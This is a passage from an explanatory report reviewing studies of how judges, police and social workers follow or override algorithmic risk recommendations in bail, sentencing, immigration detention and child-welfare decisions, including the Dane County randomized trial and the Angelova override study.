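Practice with feedback may matter too. When Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, only 10 included conditions that told participants the right answer after each case. When participants got both this feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the combination beat the better of the two alone by an estimated 0.30, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31. No study randomly assigned the feedback, so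 other differences between the experiments could explain the gap. If feedback is the cause, courts would find it hard to benefit, because judges get so little of it.

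## What judges and officials do with a machine's recommendation

Most experiments on combining human and machine judgment used students or online workers, who had no crowded court list and faced no public criticism if a decision went wrong. Judges and officials work under both pressures, and they differ widely in how often they follow a machine's advice. New York City judges followed a recommendation to release the defendant in only 30 percent of violent felony cases, while Spanish police officers kept a domestic violence tool's risk rating in 95 percent of cases.

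Neither figure measures how much the machine influenced anyone. A judge who never reads the recommendations will still agree with many of them, because she and the tool rely on some of the same facts. To measure influence, researchers need to know what she would have decided without the recommendation. The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, comes closest to showing this, because the judge decided about half the cases without seeing a recommendation.

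### Agreement and influence in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and other staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only for even-numbered cases. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not steer a case into either group.

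In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or time in the county. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return. An order for cash bail did not always mean jail, because some defendants paid it and went home.

The version Ben-Michael and colleagues published in September 2025 analyses 1,891 first-arrest hearings. The percentages below come from the counts in their earlier version.

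| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Decision agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, and the judge ordered one | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Tool recommended cash bail, and the judge ordered it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cash bail orders | 25% | 26% |

If we had only the right-hand column, we might conclude that the judge relied on the tool in three-quarters of cases. But he agreed with it nearly 70 percent of the time when he had not seen its recommendation. The measure of influence is the difference,

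$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{seen}) - P(\text{agree} \mid \text{not seen}) = 75.5 - 69.9 = 5.6 \text{ points}$$

With a standard error of 2.0 points, the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points. This is a net figure, so if the printout also led the judge away from the tool's answer in some cases, it influenced more decisions than the difference suggests.

Disagreement rates can be misread in the same way. A Harvard news article about Ben-Michael and colleagues reported that the judge rejected 30 percent of recommendations, but that figure comes from the hearings in which he had no recommendation. When he had one, he departed from it in 24.5 percent of cases.

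The printout hardly changed how often the judge ordered cash bail overall, because he ordered it somewhat more often for people the tool rated as risky and less often for the others.

### Effects on errors

The judge could make two kinds of error. He could release someone who then misbehaved, which the court can observe, or order cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, which it cannot. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random assignment to get around this. The share of defendants who would behave well after a signature bond should be the same in both groups. If the judge released more of them when he had the printout, he must have ordered unnecessary bail for correspondingly fewer. Let *g* be the share of all defendants whom the judge released and who then behaved well, and *u* the share for whom he ordered unnecessary bail. Then

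$$u_{\text{with}} - u_{\text{without}} = g_{\text{without}} - g_{\text{with}}$$

For example, suppose that without the printout, the judge releases 50 people who behave well out of every 100 defendants, and with it he releases 53. Three fewer people then face unnecessary bail, whether 60 or 80 of the 100 would have behaved well if released.

This method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption is slightly doubtful, because the judge usually mentioned the tool's results in front of the defendant. But hearing a risk score seems unlikely to have changed many people's later behaviour.

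The printout had no statistically significant effect on the judge's errors about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. For new crimes, a rough calculation from the counts in Imai and colleagues suggests that the error rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower with the printout, plus or minus roughly 7 points. The data therefore can't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. But the printout changed the judge's decisions so little that it had little opportunity to improve them.

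### The tool and a language model alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results possible if the tool's recommendations had been applied automatically. Even in the best case, this would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judge did. The tool recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge ordered it in about 25 percent.

Whether this makes the judge better depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. For new crimes, the judge clearly did better than the tool if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tested, from 0.01 to 100.

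Greiner, who ran the trial with Ben-Michael and colleagues, said afterwards that the tool had apparently been set too harshly. The county could fix that by changing the table that turns scores into recommendations, which is much easier than changing how a judge decides.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Meta's language model Llama 3 to recommend cash bail or release for each defendant. Its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions, overall and in every group of defendants they examined. This is weak evidence about what language models could do in a bail court, because Llama 3 is several generations old and received only the PSA's inputs, without the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments. The result does show that replacing a points system with a language model is not enough to improve recommendations based on the same few facts.

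### One judge, and the final data

Jason Hanson, a court commissioner (a judicial officer who handles first appearances), conducted the overwhelming majority of the trial's hearings, as Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) note in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, which gives interim results. The 1,891 cases provide good evidence about how he used the PSA, but another judge might have used it differently.

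Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and the facts behind it. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he suspected it came from a hurried debate about community standards. He called the PSA the best tool he had and believed it improved his decisions. He said he would be astonished if it turned out to have no effect on defendants' behaviour or time in jail. A judge's own account is evidently a poor way to find out whether a tool works.

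He also thought he had become better at guessing the scores without a printout. If so, the tool influenced some decisions in the comparison group too, and the 5.6-point difference understates its effect. A trial that assigned some judges to use the tool and others to work without it would avoid this problem, but it would need many judges.

The published analysis uses only about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarise the final results for all 30 months. Decisions again moved modestly toward the tool. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58 percent when it was not. Yet 28 percent of all defendants in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in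 the other group. There was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either. (The interim data had hinted that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but only 400 of those defendants were women.)

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the PSA did not distinguish risky defendants from safer ones well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only slightly with the score. A judge who follows such a score more closely mainly shifts cash bail from some defendants to others who are about equally risky.

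The other explanation is that bail itself had little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. If so, even a perfect tool could not have reduced misconduct much. But it could still have spared people unnecessary bail, so this explains the unchanged crime rate better than it explains the judge's unchanged errors.

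### Kentucky: the same score with a new recommendation

Hanson said he cared more about the scores than about the recommendation. But in Kentucky, adding a recommendation changed bail decisions even though the scores stayed the same. Judges there could already see whether a tool rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy began recommending that they not require money bail from anyone rated low or moderate.

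Albright compared how decisions changed for these defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent relative to the high-risk group. This overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some had been ignoring.

To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk rating, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. Judges' decisions also changed at that boundary before the policy, and the size of the change implies that they were already using the ratings in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 percent, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent near the boundary between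 moderate and high risk.

A second check covered people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, such as a previous conviction or missed court date. Judges have little need of a tool to see that these people are low risk, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge could expect if a release went wrong. Suppose a judge releases a defendant whenever

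$$r \times B < C$$

where *r* is the risk of misconduct, *B* is the cost to the judge if a released defendant misbehaves, and *C* is the cost the judge attaches to detention. If *B* is 10 and *C* is 2, the judge releases people with a risk below 20 percent. If a recommendation to release takes away a fifth of the blame, *B* falls to 8 and the threshold rises to 25 percent. The judge now releases defendants whose risk is between 20 and 25 percent, although the estimate of their risk has not changed.

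The results fit this account but do not prove it, because the policy also made release the default for most defendants and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Stevenson's earlier study of the same reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that a few words were enough of a reason, and that the change in bail decisions faded as judges returned to their old habits. Fear of blame alone does not obviously explain why the change faded, since the recommendation would presumably still have protected judges from blame.

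### Virginia: who received leniency

Virginia brought risk tools into sentencing in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation to divert them from jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range. Judges could disregard either recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the tools' influence by comparing offenders just above and just below a cutoff, who had nearly the same risk scores but received different recommendations. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff received sentences about 34 percent longer than those just below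 it.

In Virginia, the recommendations changed many sentences, even though judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. In Dane County, the judge often agreed with the tool, but it had little influence on his decisions.

The tool did not achieve its purpose for nonviolent offenders. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones, and overall incarceration stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which suggests the judges did not find the scores helpful.

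Age explains part of why judges departed from the tool's recommendations. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young offenders high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less blameworthy, and Virginia's judges continued to do so. The tool increased young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. A study that counted only reoffending would record many of these departures as mistakes, although the judges had a lawful reason for them.

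The pattern by race is harder to explain with a lawful reason. Black defendants had higher scores on average, but they received harsher sentences even than white defendants with the same score. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because judges there were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

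Sentences for sex offenders fell on average, the opposite of what the state intended, even though the tool could only authorise longer ones. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have given judges political cover to be lenient, as Albright suspects happened in Kentucky.

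### New York City: a large study without a comparison group

The largest recent count of how often judges agree with a tool is *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), from the Data Collaborative for Justice, a research centre in New York. It covers 251,917 hearings from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool predicts whether a defendant will attend every court date. It then recommends release without bail or supervision, recommends against it, or recommends that the judge consider all options. It recommended such release for 88 percent of defendants.

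The first three columns of figures below are from the study. The last two show how often a judge would have followed each kind of advice if her decisions had been unrelated to it.

| Charge | Released, all cases | Judge followed release advice | Judge followed advice against release | Release advice, if unrelated | Advice against, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 25% | 30% | 96% | 25% | 75% |
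| Nonviolent felony | 42% | 51% | 89% | 42% | 58% |
| Misdemeanor | 78% | 83% | 75% | 78% | 22% |

In violent felony cases, judges followed 30 percent of the advice to release and 96 percent of the advice against release. Most of this gap reflects how strict judges are with people accused of violence, rather than a tendency to follow only strict advice. Judges released only a quarter of these defendants, and a judge who released a quarter of them at random would have followed 25 percent of the advice to release and 75 percent of the advice against it.

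Judges' decisions agree with the tool's recommendations more often than chance would produce, especially for misdemeanors when the tool advised against release. This may be because judges read the recommendation, or because they noticed the same missed court dates that had lowered the defendant's score. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether judges considered the tool. In the records, a judge who reads a recommendation and rejects it looks the same as one who never reads it. The data therefore do not support the headline of Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*, an interview with one of the researchers, which implies that judges are "ignoring" the tool.

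Judges using the same tool treated defendants with the same recommendation very differently. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed 72 percent of release recommendations, while judges in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed 39 to 43 percent. In violent felony cases, judges across the city followed release recommendations for 48 percent of people accused of assault and 11 percent of those facing firearm charges. These differences arose even though the designers had used behavioural science to make sure that judges would adopt the tool, according to ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment*.

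Judges also followed the tool's release recommendations at different rates by race. In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release for almost the same share of Black, Hispanic and white defendants, between 77 and 78 percent. Among those it recommended for release, judges released 26 percent of Black, 32 percent of Hispanic and 43 percent of white defendants. After Goh and colleagues controlled for the charge, criminal history, housing and other factors, the gap between Black and white defendants fell from 17 percentage points to 9.

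They argue that judges gave too much weight to old convictions and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted. That would be the double-counting error described earlier, in which a judge treats a score and the facts behind it as separate evidence. The remaining 9 points are harder to interpret because the study had only broad categories of charge. One category combined robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping, so some of the gap could come from differences in how serious the accusations were.

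Whether judges were wrong to be so strict depends partly on the law. New York judges may set bail only to secure the defendant's return to court, and people accused of violent felonies return at least as often as others. But the statute also lists factors that judges must consider, including any history of using a gun and, since 2022, whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. Goh and colleagues point out that among people accused of a violent felony whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 92 percent attended every court date. That figure excludes the defendants judges held, who may have been riskier in ways the tool missed.

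### Places where officials rarely depart from the machine

According to the lawsuit described earlier, ICE's New York office released nearly half of the people its tool rated low risk from immigration detention when the tool could recommend release, and very few once it no longer could. Officers had often declined to release people when the tool allowed it, but they almost never released anyone on their own initiative.

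Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman that found a similar change across the agency, where release rates fell by half after the recommendations ended. ICE changed the tool's risk predictions at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to the end of the recommendations alone. Enforcement policy was also becoming stricter, and officers may have responded to that.

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software returns a risk level that determines how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise this level but cannot lower it. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the automatic rating in 95 percent of cases.

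Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risks, including the risk that they will reoffend or become violent. The ratings inform decisions about leave and parole. Saura and Aragó reported in the newspaper La Vanguardia in 2021 that staff departed from the tool's rating in 3.2 percent of cases.

Rubber-stamping probably explains part of these rates, but the officials who can override the rating also help to produce it. A police officer who thinks a woman is in serious danger may record the suspect's threats as more severe, and the software will then return the high rating the officer expected. A prison psychologist can do the same with a question about a prisoner's attitude. Disagreement that would appear as an override in a New York court can therefore be hidden in the answers officials enter. A clerk who fills in the PSA from court records has much less room to adjust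 the answers.

The rule against lowering a VioGén rating also hides disagreement, because officers who think a rating is too high have to keep it, and the case counts as agreement. To measure the system's influence, the police could ask officers to record their own rating before the software shows its result. They could also withhold the result in a random sample of cases until the officer had decided on protection. The second test would be hard to justify unless a specialist reviewed those cases immediately, since a mistake could be fatal.

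### Experiments with officials

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong. Frequent agreement with a machine is not enough to show this bias, because the machine may usually be right. Researchers can test for it by giving officials machine advice that conflicts with other evidence.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Three groups of participants, the third made up of 1,345 civil servants, made a personnel decision with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other information about the person. In each group, some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. No group followed the algorithm more than the expert. This does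 not show that officials scrutinise advice well, since they could be equally uncritical of both sources.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in their second study but not among the civil servants. By the time they tested the civil servants, the Netherlands had had a scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. This may have made the civil servants unusually alert to discrimination, so the result may not hold in other countries or at times without such a scandal.

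In an experiment with American judges, a risk assessment affected poor and affluent defendants differently. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, gave 340 judges a written case in which the defendant was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and gave some of them a risk assessment as well. The assessment reduced the share of judges who would incarcerate the affluent defendant from 59.5 to 44.4 percent, but raised the share who would incarcerate the poor one from 45.8 to 61.2 percent.

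The judges may have read the score as a reason for concern about a poor defendant and as reassurance about an affluent one. Without the score, they were more lenient to the poor defendant, perhaps because they regarded poverty as a partial excuse. The risk assessment may have shifted their attention from blame to danger. The sentences were hypothetical, but the pattern resembles Virginia's, where the effect of a high score depended on the defendant's race. A tool that gives two people the same score can still increase partiality if judges respond to that score differently.

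### Why some advice is followed and other advice is not

Fear of blame is the most plausible reason that advice to detain and advice to release work differently. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have come back to court. Advice to detain therefore supports the choice that is already safer for the judge, while following advice to release means accepting a risk. Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges seeking re-election became more likely to follow a tool's advice to detain just before the vote, which the same asymmetry would explain.

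Kentucky's results suggest that release advice can also protect a judge from criticism. Judges in New York rejected most release advice in violent felony cases, but this does not necessarily contradict the Kentucky results. The New York study measures only how often judges agreed with the tool, whereas the Kentucky study measures a change in decisions, so New York's judges might have released even fewer people without the tool. The protection may also be weaker when the accusation is serious, because reporters are unlikely to accept a formula's prediction that an accused gunman would come to court as an excuse for releasing him.

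The Dane County judge followed advice to release defendants 89 percent of the time but advice to impose cash bail only 52 percent of the time, a difference that fear of blame does not fully explain. He released most defendants whether or not he had the printout, much as New York's judges released most people accused of misdemeanors. In both places, judges most often agreed with advice that matched what they usually did. A county that introduces a tool to change its judges' habits should expect them to be most resistant to recommendations that depart from those habits.

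Defaults matter because they determine what happens when the official does nothing. A VioGén rating stands unless the officer raises it. A judge at a New York bail hearing has to announce an order in every case, and rejecting the recommendation takes no more effort than accepting it. Kentucky's reform made the lenient choice the default, which may be why it had a large effect at first.

Requiring officials to give reasons only when they depart from a recommendation also makes agreement the easier choice, even when they have doubts. In Dane County, Hanson put part of this burden on prosecutors by asking them to explain why they wanted something different from the recommendation. They often struggled to respond because they had received the printout only minutes before the hearing.

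Lack of time can lead people to ignore a machine's recommendation as well as to rubber-stamp it. Hearings in Dane County usually lasted 3 to 7 minutes, with 20 to 40 defendants in an afternoon. That is too little time to investigate whether a score is wrong, so a judge may accept it, or may rely instead on the charge, the record and what the prosecutor asks for. When the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, Hanson normally ordered one. The printout was also available at later bail reviews in the same county, but Greiner and colleagues found that few judges chose to consult it.

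## When an override improves on the machine

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether overrides help. In one large American city, bail judges overrode their risk tool in about 18 percent of cases. About nine in ten of those judges would have done better to follow the tool's ranking of defendants, while the other tenth improved on it. This result seems to conflict with the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the tool.

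The more detailed figures here come from Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper, which gives the same 90 and 10 percent as the published abstract. The working paper covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The mid-Atlantic city built its own points-based tool and has updated it several times. The tool recommended detention for the roughly 16 percent of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. Judges rejected 54 percent of those recommendations but only 12 percent of recommendations to release.

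The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. Besides the scores, the report listed facts that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge and signs of mental illness. Most of the judges' private information in this study was therefore in the report.

### Judge and tool at the same release rate

A judge may override a tool because she disagrees about which defendants are risky, or just because she wants to release more or fewer people. To isolate the disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 percent of defendants, the comparison was with releasing the 85 percent who had the lowest scores. The effect of judge *j*'s overrides is then

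$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{tool}}(r_j)$$

*M*<sub>j</sub> is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. *M*<sub>tool</sub>(*r*<sub>j</sub>) is the share who would have done so if the court had released the same proportion of defendants, *r*<sub>j</sub>, in order of the tool's score. A positive difference means the overrides made decisions less accurate. The difference is zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does but sets a different threshold.

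Court records show *M*<sub>j</sub>, but not *M*<sub>tool</sub>, because judges jailed some of the people the tool would have released. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the missing outcomes:

1. Take all defendants below some score, such as everyone the tool recommended releasing. Each judge receives about the same mix of them.
2. For each judge, plot the share of this group she released against the share of those released who misbehaved.
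3. Draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. This estimates how the whole group would behave if a judge released everyone in it. For defendants the tool recommended releasing, the answer was 13.8 percent.
4. Repeat this for other scores, which gives the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.

Arnold and colleagues used the same kind of extrapolation to estimate racial disparities in New York City. The final step in the study discussed here was to allow for chance, which can make a judge with few cases look skilled or unskilled. The study therefore estimates what share of judges did better or worse than the tool, without grading each one.

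### Most overrides made decisions worse

At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher under the judges than under the tool. The city could have avoided roughly 300 cases of misconduct a year without jailing more people. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

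The average effect is more certain than the shares. Its standard error is 0.5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the 69 percent has a standard error of 14 points, so anything from about 41 to 97 percent is plausible. The share of judges who beat the tool could be as high as 22 percent or close to zero. The evidence that judges differ in skill is stronger, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise. The differences between judges were therefore not just luck, though this does not prove that the best judges were better than the tool.

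The comparison with random release implies that judges jailed safer people than they released. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, of whom 15.9 percent misbehaved. The study estimates that if judges had released everyone, only 14.7 percent would have misbehaved. If both figures are right, only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved. But the 14.7 percent could easily be two points too low. If the true figure were 16.7 percent, about 21 percent of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, and judges as a group would have done better than random release. The finding that judges did worse than the tool is much more certain than the finding that many did worse than random release.

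Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of judges had a smaller gap between white and non-white release rates than the tool did. Judges who were more accurate than the tool were also more likely to have a smaller gap, so the less accurate judges were not sacrificing accuracy for fairness.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out what made some judges better, Angelova and colleagues put judges who had at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the tool in a less skilled group and everyone else in a more skilled group. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher in the less skilled group than under the tool, and 1.5 points lower in the more skilled group. Sorting judges by their results probably exaggerates this gap somewhat.

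The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the tool about equally often and gave similar weight to age, charges and criminal record. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from these recorded facts, and the two models performed almost identically, slightly worse than the tool. The more skilled judges did better than their model, while the less skilled judges did worse than theirs. Most judges in this study, like those in New York City, did worse than a model of their own decisions, but the exceptions show that departing from one's usual policy can help.

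The difference therefore probably lies in how judges used facts that the tool ignored. Less skilled judges were more reluctant to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports noted aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

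In a survey of 28 of the judges about when they set money bail, the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors, particularly race, while the more skilled gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. A defendant's means matter because a poor, low-risk defendant who cannot afford bail stays in jail, while a riskier defendant with money can pay and leave. Among defendants with the same score, less skilled judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. More skilled judges made more use of supervision, orders to stay away from a victim, and drug or alcohol conditions.

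If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, the more skilled judges' advantage may come partly from the conditions they imposed rather than from better predictions. The method attributes the advantage to the judge in either case. A court that wanted to copy these judges would need to know which explanation was right, because it could add treatment to the tool's recommendations without giving judges more discretion.

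Judges also differed in how they reacted after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another violent felony while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, less skilled judges released unrelated defendants 5.6 percentage points less often, while more skilled judges hardly changed. The difference between the two groups of judges is just short of statistical significance, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not measurably fall, so the judges were not using the news to pick out riskier people.

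Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group. Years of experience, gender, race, party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor made no detectable difference. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work trains people to decide quickly without considering alternatives. They may be right, but they tested eight characteristics. Even if none of them mattered, at least one would appear significant by chance about a third of the time, so this is not enough evidence to choose judges by their former jobs.

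### What the method assumes

The estimates depend on extending the line to a release rate of 100 percent. If the true relationship bends where there are few judges, the estimate of the tool's misconduct rate will be wrong. Angelova and colleagues checked this by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge for each score and assuming the worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. Unlike the test for racial bias at the margin, the method does not assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would. That assumption fails if judges differ in skill.

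The method also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The city's law supports this assumption, since judges there may consider a fact only if it bears on that risk. A judge might still care more about violence than about missed hearings, but the results were similar when the study counted only violent arrests or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. They also held within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, where at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool. None of these checks would detect a judge with a different aim, such as releasing parents for their children's sake.

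Finally, every judge in the study had the tool's output, so the results compare judges assisted by the tool to the tool alone. They cannot show how the judges would have done without it.

### Why the Dane County result was different

The Dane County trial differed from this study in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Built and updated on local defendants | PSA, with the same points in many places |
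| Tool's threshold | Adjusted to each judge's release rate | Left as the county had set it |
| Decision measured | Whether the defendant got out before trial | Whether the judge ordered cash bail |
| Judges | 62 | Almost entirely one |
| Information besides the tool | Mostly a written report | Police account and lawyers' arguments |

How the threshold is treated could be enough to reverse the result. Suppose 25 of 100 defendants would commit a new crime if released on a promise to return. Suppose also that the tool ranks defendants better than the judge does but recommends bail too often.

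| | Judge | Tool at its own threshold | Tool at the judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants given cash bail | 25 | 36 | 25 |
| … who would have offended | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| … who would not (unnecessary bail) | 16 | 22 | 14 |
| Released defendants who offend | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| All errors | 32 | 33 | 28 |

The judge makes fewer errors than the tool does at the county's setting, and her advantage grows if unnecessary bail is the worse error. But the tool would do better than the judge if it recommended bail as often as she orders it. The Dane County analysis compares the equivalent of the first two columns, and the study of the mid-Atlantic city compares the equivalent of the first and last.

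Researchers could test this explanation with existing records by lowering the PSA's rate of bail recommendations to match the judge's and repeating the analysis. The method Ben-Michael and colleagues used allows this because it can evaluate any rule that produces a recommendation for every case.

The threshold is probably only part of the explanation. The quality of the tool may also matter, since a better tool is harder for a judge to improve on. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule, based on the PSA's scores, for deciding when the judge should follow its recommendation. The rule they found would have him follow it only when the scores for missing court and new crime were relatively high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. It improved the error rate by just 0.4 percentage points. The search was deliberately cautious, counting only gains that held under the worst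 assumptions about unobserved outcomes, so the PSA may be more useful than this suggests. But the final trial data showed that missed court dates rose only slightly with the PSA's score. In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, released defendants whom the tool had recommended detaining were almost 15 percentage points more likely to misbehave than those it had recommended releasing.

Studies that measure different decisions can classify the same defendant differently. A defendant who pays cash bail and goes home counts as released in the mid-Atlantic study, but may count as having been given bail unnecessarily in the Dane County trial. The Dane County trial also recorded days in jail, so researchers could recount its cases by who actually got out.

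The data cannot show how much depends on the judge. If one judge in ten can beat a good tool, Dane County's commissioner may be one of them, or he may have done better only because the PSA's threshold was too harsh. Among cases where the tool recommended cash bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence that having the printout made him better at rejecting wrong recommendations. Neither study can show whether judges do better when they hear from lawyers, because judges in each place mostly had the same kind of information. A trial with many judges, some of whom decided from the report alone, could answer both questions.

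The two results are compatible because most judges ranked defendants less well than a good local tool did, while one judge did better than a weaker tool's harsh recommendations.

### Screening reports of child abuse

The evidence for human overrides is more favourable in child welfare, where agencies also use risk tools. A worker who receives a report of suspected abuse or neglect has to decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The tool originally combined predictions of two events, the child's removal from home and a new report about the child. If the removal score was 18 or higher, a worker who did not want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval.

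For a time, a software fault made some database searches wrongly return zeros, which corrupted some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could see when a score did not fit the case.

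This does not mean that workers noticed the fault. Only correct scores reflect the records, so a worker who read just the records would also agree with correct scores more often. But workers' decisions changed after the tool was introduced, which suggests that they were using it. Most of the errors were small and hard to spot. Workers probably treated the score as one piece of evidence, which limited the damage when it was wrong.

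Workers' overrides also seem to have narrowed racial gaps. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than the decisions workers made with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities after the tool was introduced. Both findings can be true if workers offset the tool's larger gap and left disparities about where they were before.

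A smaller gap does not prove that the overrides were accurate, but workers had good reason to doubt some high scores. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that it later stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. In bail cases, by contrast, *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) cites evidence that judges' overrides more often favour white defendants. Human discretion can reduce a tool's racial disparities or add to them, so an agency has to measure its effect.

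The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial in Colorado. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 families reported to a child welfare agency. Teams of about five social workers reviewed the cases. In a randomly selected share of cases, the team could consult a score that predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21 percent lower among children in those cases, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

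Hospital records are a valuable measure here because they exist whether or not the agency investigated. Bail researchers have no such record for people in jail.

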